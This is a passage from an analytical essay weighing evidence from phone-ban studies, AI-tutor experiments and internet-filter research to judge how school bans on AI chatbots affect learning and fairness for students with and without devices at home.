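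The best-designed study took place at ten higher education institutions in India. Alp Sungu of Wharton and two colleagues randomly assigned nearly 17,000 students, by field of study, either to leave their phones in cubbies before class or to keep them. Giving up phones raised grades by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, and by more among weaker and first-year students, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025).

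The Indian researchers also checked enforcement unusually well. Silicon Canals reports that observers made 7,797 unannounced classroom checks and saw less phone use and fewer unrelated conversations in classes under the rule. Teachers in those classes also spent less time on their own phones, although the rule did not apply to them, so some of the gain may have come from better teaching.

### The American studies

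Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, studied one of the ten largest US school districts after Florida restricted phones in 2023. The district went further than the state by making students keep phones silenced and in their bags all day. After a grace period of about a month, a student who broke the rule could lose the phone until the end of the day or face suspension. Student phone activity, estimated from location signals, fell by about two-thirds.

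Every school in the district had the ban, so Figlio and Özek compared the third of schools with the most phone activity before the ban to the third with the least. In the second year, scores rose 0.6 percentile points more in the heavy-use schools. That difference probably understates the ban's effect, since the light-use schools had the ban too. But the confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 points, and it may be too narrow because the calculation treats a school's successive test results as independent.

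Unexcused absences also fell, which Figlio and Özek estimate could explain nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools. There is no obvious reason an AI ban would improve attendance, so that part of the benefit probably would not carry over.

Two national studies looked at a stricter method, in which students lock their phones in a magnetic pouch all day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared 1,777 schools that adopted pouches between 2023 and 2025 with tens of thousands that did not, adjusting for size, location and student population. They published their analysis plan in advance. The average effect on test scores was close to zero, and they could rule out average gains above about 0.008 of a standard deviation. Scores rose by 0.024 of a standard deviation in high schools and fell by about half as much in middle schools.

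*Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.3 million students from autumn to spring in each of five school years. Phone pouches raised growth in mathematics and reading by about 0.01 of a standard deviation a year. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) gives the combined figure as 0.0087.

The last column below converts each result to the same unit.

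| Study | What students did with phones | Change in phone use | Rise for a student at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Left them in cubbies before class | Observers saw less | 3.4 percentile points |
| Florida | Kept them silenced in bags all day | Student activity down by about two-thirds | 0.6 in the second year |
| Allcott and colleagues | Locked them in pouches all day | All phone activity down by about 30% by the third year | At most 0.3 |
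| Burland and colleagues | Locked them in pouches all day | Phones in use down by about 20% | 0.3 a year |

The phone-use figures are not directly comparable, because those in the two national studies include adults' phones.

Burland and colleagues describe their gain of 0.01 standard deviations as one to two weeks of extra teaching. The two figures can both be right, because at that rate a whole school year is worth only about 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations, so even a good year of teaching looks small on this scale. Thomas Kane, one of the researchers, told Barshay that a pouch costs about $25, while tutoring that raises scores by much more costs thousands of dollars per student.

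The two national studies disagree more about whether the yearly effect accumulates than about its size. If students gained 0.0087 every year and kept it, they would be 0.026 ahead after three years. Their average lead over those years would be 0.017, about twice the most that Allcott and colleagues' results allow. The gap is smaller than it looks because many schools in the Allcott study had used pouches for only a year, and the studies used different tests. Thomas Dee, one of Allcott's co-authors, told ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) that he was not comfortable assuming the gains will accumulate, because the estimates are small and sensitive and cover only a few years of bans.

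If Burland and colleagues are right and the gain repeats every year from fourth to tenth grade, the grades they studied, it would total about 0.06, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 53rd. That seems worth $25 a pouch, but it would not undo the decline of about 0.3 in eighth-grade national scores since 2013.

The English and Indian results suggested that phone bans help the weakest students most. Burland and colleagues tested this and found no larger gain among students who began the year with low scores. They did find fewer students with large losses in reading, whatever their starting level.

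### Removing a device and blocking a service

Teachers told Allcott and colleagues that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13% after their schools adopted phone pouches. Some students still get around the rule, and ABC News mentions burner phones and phone-shaped rocks in the pouches. But pouches look like a better way to enforce restrictions during lessons than web filters, because a pouch shuts off every app at once, while a filter has to recognise each site.

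The effect on learning was much smaller than the effect on phone use. In-class use also fell by 25 percentage points at schools without pouches, so the pouches reduced it by about 23 points more. If scores rise in proportion to the fall in use, going from every student using a phone in class to none would raise average scores by at most about 0.035 of a standard deviation (0.008 ÷ 0.23). This is a rough calculation based on teachers' memories, but it suggests that even perfect enforcement would not have produced large gains.

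One likely reason is that students found other distractions. Figlio told The Hechinger Report that students often move to texting, games or social media on the laptops and tablets that schools still allow. Brian Jacob, another of Allcott's co-authors, suggested to the University of Michigan's Ford School that students went back to "old fashioned" distractions such as passing notes and daydreaming. The Indian classrooms had few laptops or tablets, so collecting phones removed nearly all digital distraction, and that trial had by far the largest effect in the table.

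A phone ban and a chatbot block on school laptops may therefore work better together than either does alone. With both in place, a student who can't open a chatbot on her Chromebook can't switch to her phone, and a student without her phone can't switch to her Chromebook. Florida's 2023 law did something similar for social media by restricting phones and telling districts to block social media on their networks. Figlio and Özek's comparison can't show whether the combination helped, since every school in the district had both measures.

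Neither measure covers homework, which matters more for chatbots than for phones. A phone mainly distracts a student during lessons, so removing it then prevents most of that harm, but a chatbot can do her practice for her, and much of that practice happens at home.

### Free use and guided use

The phone-ban studies compare students who have a device with students who don't, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a teacher decides how the device is used. Deng, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *From Smart Phones to Smart Students*. They randomly assigned students in Chinese language lectures at a vocational school in China to four groups. One group had no phones, and another used their phones as they liked. Teachers asked the third group to use their phones for the lesson. The fourth had a paper aid and no phones.

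Students who used phones as they liked did worse than those without phones, while those whose teachers directed their phone use did better. University of Miami's *Turning distraction into advantage in the classroom* (2025) reports a 26% improvement with guided use. The paper aid made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from the phone rather than from having an extra activity. The study covered one subject at one school, and the 26% probably reflects how well students learned particular lectures, so it shouldn't be compared with a year's growth on a standardised test. The ranking is still informative, with the ban better than free use and worse than guided use.

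### What the Turkish experiment supports

Bastani and colleagues found a partly similar pattern with AI in Turkish high schools. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor built to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did better than those who had practised without AI on the practice problems, but worse on the exam. Students who had used the tutor avoided most of that loss.

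Students probably did worse on the exam because they had let the chatbot do the work they needed to do themselves. The result is good evidence for keeping answer-giving chatbots away from students while they practise a new skill. It is also evidence against treating better homework as a sign of learning, since the same students had done well in practice.

It does not show that a school ban improves learning. The group without AI went without it for the whole practice session, whereas a student under a ban can open the same chatbot at home. A blanket ban also removes the guarded tutor, which did little or no harm. To estimate the effect of a real ban, suppose each session of copying answers costs a student c units of learning and each guided session adds g. Then:

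learning gained from a ban = c × copying sessions stopped − g × guided sessions stopped

The ban will probably stop a larger share of guided sessions than of copying sessions. Students copy answers mostly for homework, when they can easily use a tool outside the school's systems, but few would look for a replacement for a hint-giving tutor that their teacher had assigned. Suppose school systems host 100 sessions of each kind every week, and 70% of the copying moves elsewhere but only 10% of the guided use does. The ban then stops 30 copying sessions and 90 guided ones, so it improves learning only if c is more than three times g.

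In the Turkish experiment, the guarded tutor gave no clear advantage on the exam over practising without AI. If that is typical, g is close to zero and students lose very little from a ban. If guided AI works more like the guided phones in the Chinese trial, g is substantial and a ban could easily do more harm than good. A school can also avoid this tradeoff by blocking general chatbots and keeping the tutor, provided the supplier has built one that withholds answers.

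The closest comparison of a ban with permission is the Utah State programming course, where exam results were about the same under both. Permission came with interviews, which gave students a reason to understand their work and may have replaced any benefit of the ban. But the ban had no visible advantage over permission with interviews.

### The case for keeping AI from young children

New York defends its rule below ninth grade on developmental grounds. It argues that screens take the place of better activities and that generative AI does students' thinking for them.

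Evidence on how screens affect children's learning is mixed. The scoping review cites Vanderloo and colleagues (2022), who linked more screen use in early childhood to weaker readiness for school, and Dempsey and colleagues (2019), who found that children who owned a phone by age nine later did worse in reading and mathematics. Families that give a child a phone early may differ in many other ways, so these links don't establish causation. By contrast, *Do broadband subsidies for schools improve students' performance?* cites Li, Atkins and Stanton (2006), who found that computer use improved school-readiness scores among children in Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families. The effect on learning may depend more on what children do on a screen than on screen use itself.

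The evidence from phone bans doesn't suggest that younger students gain most from restrictions. Florida's elementary schools showed no significant improvement in scores, while its middle and high schools together gained 0.9 percentile points in the second year. In the national pouch study, middle schools did slightly worse after adopting pouches. The researchers suggest that younger, more impulsive students replaced phones with other disruptive behaviour (Zaske, 2026, *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*). Younger students also use phones less, so a ban removes less phone use.

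The second part of the argument is more plausible, but the Turkish experiment tested it on teenagers. If a sixteen-year-old learns less mathematics when a chatbot solves her problems, a nine-year-old who lets one write her paragraphs will probably learn less about writing. The younger child has practised less and is worse at judging when she needs help. This applies much less clearly to a reading tutor that listens to her read aloud and corrects her, since she is still doing the reading.

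New York has imposed its strictest rule on the ages with the least direct evidence, but there is still a sensible case for it. Most later schoolwork depends on reading, writing and arithmetic, and young children are unlikely to replace a blocked tool at home, so the ban should reduce their overall use. If the tools also have little proven benefit, children lose little by going a year without them. This case would fail for any tutor that a good trial showed to help children read.

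### The case for practising with AI

Supporters of access argue that students will need AI at work and should learn to use it at school. Americans heard similar arguments about the internet in the 1990s. According to NBER's summary, E-rate grew out of claims that the internet would revolutionise education and that students without it "would be left behind". The California study found no such gap in test scores over the first few years. But it didn't measure how well students could use the internet, which is the outcome most relevant to the argument about AI.

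The argument is weak when applied to young children. A seven-year-old has many years to learn to use a chatbot, and the products she would practise on today will have changed before she needs them at work.

It is stronger for high school students, although they don't seem to lack practice, since more than four in five already used generative AI for schoolwork by mid-2025. They may lack instruction in checking an answer, noticing when a confident explanation is wrong, and recognising when they have stopped thinking. Students need some knowledge of the subject to do any of this, so learning algebra without a chatbot also prepares them to use one well.

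A school can teach these skills without giving students access to chatbots all day. The programming course that taught students to work with AI is an encouraging example. New York's plan is much more modest, with 90 minutes of lessons for every high school student and about nine hours over a 36-week year for those in the Quill writing pilot. High school students in Los Angeles have less chance to practise with a teacher supervising, because the block covers them too.

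New York's pilots could help answer the question if more schools apply than the city can accept and it chooses among them by lottery, which would give it a fair comparison group. The city could then give both groups a writing or mathematics test without AI, and a second test in which students have to find the mistakes in a chatbot's answer, since a pilot could easily improve one result and not the other. The pilots will have at most 50,000 students, so they could detect only effects much larger than those of phone bans. Burland and colleagues needed 3.3 million students to detect a gain of 0.01.

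## Who bears the cost of a block

Average effects can hide large differences between students. A block most restricts students who have only the school's equipment to use, and barely restricts classmates who have their own laptops and phones.

### Two students under the same ban

Suppose Anna and Beth each send a chatbot ten requests a week for schoolwork. Anna has a laptop and a paid AI account at home, and sends only two of the requests from school devices. Beth has only a school Chromebook, so she sends all ten from it. The school then blocks AI on its devices, both in class and at home.

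Anna moves her two blocked requests to her own laptop and loses a little time. Beth borrows her mother's phone when she can, which is enough for two requests a week. Their combined use falls from 20 requests to 12, and all eight lost requests are Beth's. A district that surveyed them would find that a third of the blocked use (4 of 12 requests) had moved elsewhere, although Anna moved both of her blocked requests and Beth moved only two of her ten.

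Whether Beth is worse off depends on what she was asking for. Suppose a request is worth one unit if the answer helps a student learn, and minus one if it does her work for her.

| Share of requests that help | Either student, before the ban | Anna, after | Beth, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +6 | +6 | +1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −6 | −6 | −1.2 |

If most requests help, the ban takes away most of Beth's gain and none of Anna's. If most do harm, the ban protects Beth but not Anna. People who say bans hurt poor students and people who say bans protect them can therefore agree completely about whom a ban restricts, while disagreeing about whether the requests it blocks mostly help or harm.

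The table makes the ban look slightly better than it is, because Beth will probably use her mother's phone only for urgent work, and what she asks the AI then may be worse for her than the requests she gives up.

### Dependence on filtered access

*Fencing Out Knowledge* (Batch, 2014), an American Library Association report, argued that CIPA had created "two classes of students", one with unfiltered internet at home and one with only filtered internet at school. At the time, about 60 million Americans, or one in five, had neither home broadband nor a smartphone.

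The report's best evidence is a survey of 2,462 teachers by the Pew Research Center and two partners. It found that 48% of teachers who worked in cities or taught the poorest students said filters had a major impact, compared with 24% of those whose students came from middle- or upper-income families. Only 18% of the teachers with poorer or urban students said that all or almost all of their students had the digital tools they needed at home.

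The gap between 48% and 24% may exist because poorer schools chose stricter filters, or because the same filter did more damage where students couldn't finish the work at home. A district can loosen a filter in an afternoon, but getting students internet at home takes longer. The survey doesn't separate the two explanations, but teachers of the poorest students were also twice as likely to say that their school's phone rules had a major impact on their teaching, which suggests that those schools restricted technology more in general.

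This is decent evidence that filters got in the way more in poorer schools, but it doesn't measure how much less students learned. Batch recommended research on how filtering affects achievement. The teachers were also unusual, since they taught Advanced Placement courses or belonged to a national writing network. Google, which owns some of the services that schools were blocking, helped pay for the report.

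About a third of public libraries, and more than 40% of those in cities, turned down E-rate discounts to avoid having to filter. Libraries in poor areas can least afford to do this. Their patrons either get filtered internet access or lose whatever the library can't buy without the discount.

The number of blocked pages is also a poor measure of how much each one matters. Caroline Richardson, who led the JAMA study of health pages, pointed out that the people least likely to have internet at home were also at highest risk of some of the illnesses they might read about online. "It's not clear that everybody will find the information some other way," she said in PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002). Her study tested software, not patients, so this is an inference, but it seems sound. If a page about a sexually transmitted infection is blocked, a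 teenager with a computer at home and a family doctor loses a few minutes, while one with neither may not get the information at all.

Smartphones have become much more common since these studies, so many fewer people now depend completely on a school or library for internet access. Phones also give better access to a blocked chatbot than they did to blocked websites in 2014, when some sites didn't work properly on small screens. Beth's situation is probably uncommon among American high school students and more common among younger children.

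Many students now get their computers from school. In CDT's *Off Task* (2023), 85% of teachers said their school would provide or maintain a device for every student. A school device helps a family that can't afford a laptop, but a family that can afford one may also decide not to buy it. If the filter is on the device, both families have a filtered computer at home.

### Students looking for blocked subjects

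Home access is less useful to a student who can't safely search there. A gay teenager whose parents check the family computer may have nowhere private to search except school, and asking a teacher to unblock a page could reveal his sexuality.

Filters have long overblocked results for such searches. In the JAMA study, filters at intermediate settings blocked about 5% of health pages overall, but 20% to 27% of the harmless results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". In CDT's 2023 survey, about eight in ten LGBTQ+ students said that filters sometimes made assignments hard to complete, and a similar share had been blocked from content they thought students should be able to see. The figures for other students were just under seven in ten, a moderate gap.

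In CDT's 2024 survey, Black and Hispanic students were also more likely than white students to say that their school tended to block content about students of colour or immigrants. Students can't see the filter's settings, so their answers are impressions.

Teachers at Title I schools, which receive federal money because they have many poor students, were more likely than other teachers to say that filters made assignments harder (62% against 50%). They were also more likely to have received training on filters (71% against 51%), so they may have been better at noticing the problem.

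A blanket AI ban is fairer than an internet filter in one respect, because it blocks questions about algebra and questions about coming out equally. It still harms students more if they have nobody else to ask.

### Unequal enforcement

New York City banned phones in all its schools from 2006 to 2015. In many schools, students could keep a phone in their bag as long as nobody saw it. Schools with metal detectors applied the ban strictly, and their students paid to store their phones nearby during the day. Even at a dollar a day, storage would cost $180 over a school year. The schools with detectors tended to serve poorer neighbourhoods, so the families who paid were often those least able to afford it.

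The city's policy was a general rule with no fee for poor students, but it led to one because of equipment that only some schools had. An AI ban could become unequal in the same way, because some schools watch their students much more closely than others.

Education Week reported that, in CDT's 2023 survey, teachers in Title I schools and special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of a student whom the police had contacted over something monitoring software flagged. LGBTQ+ students reported more discipline from monitoring than their classmates did. In the same survey, 89% of students with a disability plan said their school monitored them online, compared with 78% of students without one.

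Software on a school laptop records far more about a student who depends on it for everything. If Beth tries to open a blocked chatbot every evening, the district logs each attempt, while Anna's conversations on her own laptop leave no record at school. A principal who used the logs to find rule-breakers would discipline Beth, who got no help from AI, and miss Anna, who did. A school could avoid this by treating a blocked attempt as a failed request rather than an offence.

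### Women, men and obedience

A ban can also disadvantage the students who obey it. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) reported a Norwegian experiment in which a ban lowered women's intended use of AI more than men's. They described an imaginary eight-week course to 595 students at a leading business school and randomly assigned each student to be told that the professor either allowed or forbade ChatGPT.

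| Likely or very likely to use ChatGPT | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professor allows it | 87.3% | 82.8% |
| Professor forbids it | 66.7% | 45.6% |

The professor's ban on ChatGPT would deter about 45% of the women who would otherwise have used it, but only 24% of the men. When the professor allowed ChatGPT, the difference in use between men and women was small enough to be due to chance.

Women with the highest admission grades reacted most strongly. This finding is less certain than the overall gap because only 328 students gave a usable grade. Dividing them into five grade bands, two sexes and two rules leaves an average of about 16 in each group.

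These are only intentions, and women may be more reluctant than men to tell a researcher they would break a rule. If so, the true gap is smaller. Carvajal and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because it would have to affect top women more than other women. That is plausible, though, since students with excellent grades may care more about appearing honest.

The gap fits what the students reported doing in real life, where 23.3% of the men and 10.7% of the women paid for an AI account. Among the women, 50% disagreed that using ChatGPT on assignments is cheating, compared with 64% of the men.

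It is harder to say whether obeying a ban harms women. In the same study, 1,143 Norwegian managers rated imaginary job candidates. They rated women with top grades 7.6% higher if the women had AI skills, but gave men no similar increase. If those ratings carry over to real hiring, a ban that mainly stops women from practising could hurt their careers, though it could also help them learn more economics. More immediately, an unenforced ban favours students willing to ignore it, and more of those in the student sample were men.

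### Unequal access to AI

AI use was already uneven before the 2026 bans. In a follow-up brief, College Board described a "modern digital divide across schools" and found that AI use and attitudes varied with demographics, achievement and type of school. The brief was based on more than 10,000 survey responses from students, parents and teachers between June 2024 and June 2025.

Students who get less help from the standard lesson may have more reason to use AI. In CDT's 2023 survey, as LAist reported, 72% of students with disabilities had used generative AI, compared with 58% of all students. Overall use has risen much since then, so the gap may have closed. A student still learning English can also use AI to translate, and her parents may struggle to help with an English essay. New York's exemptions are meant for both groups.

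A ban also stops the school from giving every student the same tool, which is its best way to narrow the gap. Anna's paid account gives her more than Beth can get from a free account on a borrowed phone. If the school provides an approved AI tutor, both students have the same tool for at least part of the day.

Equal access to AI can make people's work more equal without making their skills more equal. Cruces et al. (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found that people with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations when nobody had AI, and by 0.139 when everybody did. AI closed three-quarters of the gap, but a gap remained in a later exercise that everyone did without it. The smaller gap matters to an employer who wants the task done, but a school mostly cares how well people do without AI.

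### How a block might protect students with less support

If unguarded AI use harms learning, Beth's lack of alternatives is an advantage. The most striking evidence of harm comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which used records of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The records cover up to 30 months, during which about 80% of the students started using AI. Within six months of starting, these students' homework scores rose by 18% and their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%, relative to students who never started.

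Most of the harm seems to come from students who let AI do their homework. After more than five months, 81% of AI users finished assignments faster than the quickest non-users. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores to them.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The 20% fall was 1.4 standard deviations of students' average exam scores, which is very large given that the lost homework time was only 5% or 6% of their weekly study. Students also chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. But scores fell by about 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week, and by about 30% among those who used it for five hours or more.

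The harm looks widespread rather than concentrated among struggling students. Scores fell by 24% of the overall average in the top third of students and by 16% in the bottom third. If scores followed a bell curve, the top third began about 15% above average and the bottom third about 15% below, so both groups lost around a fifth of their starting score. Boys lost a little more than girls, mainly because they used AI more, so the women in Norway who would obey a ban might be protecting themselves.

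Achievement is different from support, though. A student whose parents sit with her while she does her homework is less likely to hand it to a chatbot, whatever her grades. Other studies suggest that the way students use AI could widen existing gaps. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that students from higher-ranked universities, or with more prior knowledge, gained more from AI help and tended to use it more actively and critically. Open access could therefore help students who have learned to question a chatbot's answers and harm those who haven't. Phone bans once seemed to protect weaker students, because an early English study found gains mainly among low achievers, but a much larger American study did not find that pattern.

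The evidence that AI harms learning isn't uniform either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students who placed less value on learning were more likely to delegate the work to it. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect in an experiment with 572 students.

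In both experiments, students studied a topic in a single supervised session. The Chinese students had months of homework and good reason to finish it quickly, which is much closer to Beth's situation. The Chinese study therefore seems the better guide to what a teenager will do with an ordinary chatbot, while the experiments seem to better show what she could do with one if she wanted to learn.

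Even if the ban protects Beth's learning, it may lower her marks relative to Anna's. Suppose both would score 100 on homework and exams without AI. If AI changes Anna's scores as it did the average Chinese user's, she gets 118 on homework and 80 on exams, while Beth stays at 100 on both. Anna then gets the higher overall grade whenever homework counts for more than about 53% of it, even though she has learned less.

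### Facts that would decide it

A district needs to know how many students are in Beth's position. It could ask families whether a child has her own phone or computer to use in the evening, and whether anyone pays for an AI account. If almost every high school student has an alternative, a block in high schools causes little unfairness and provides little protection. The answer will be different for eight-year-olds.

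Judging the ban also requires knowing what those students did with AI before it. If the reading and mathematics programs in New York's younger grades mostly gave hints and made children do the work, a child with no help at home has lost something useful. If older students without their own computers were mainly pasting homework questions into a general chatbot, the ban has probably helped them. Usage records from before September, with names removed, would help show which was more common.

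Exam results could then test the two accounts. Los Angeles could compare closed-book scores for students with and without their own devices, before and after the ban, and make the same comparison in a district that still allows AI. If the students without devices gain ground, the ban is protecting them, and if they fall behind, it is harming them. Homework marks would be useless for this, because Anna's would go up either way.

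How much a block hurts each student also depends on what the school offers instead. Beth loses much less if her teacher stays after class to explain the algebra, or if her Chromebook still has a tutor that gives hints but not answers. Anna would hardly notice either one, so these measures would most help the students whom the block restricts most.
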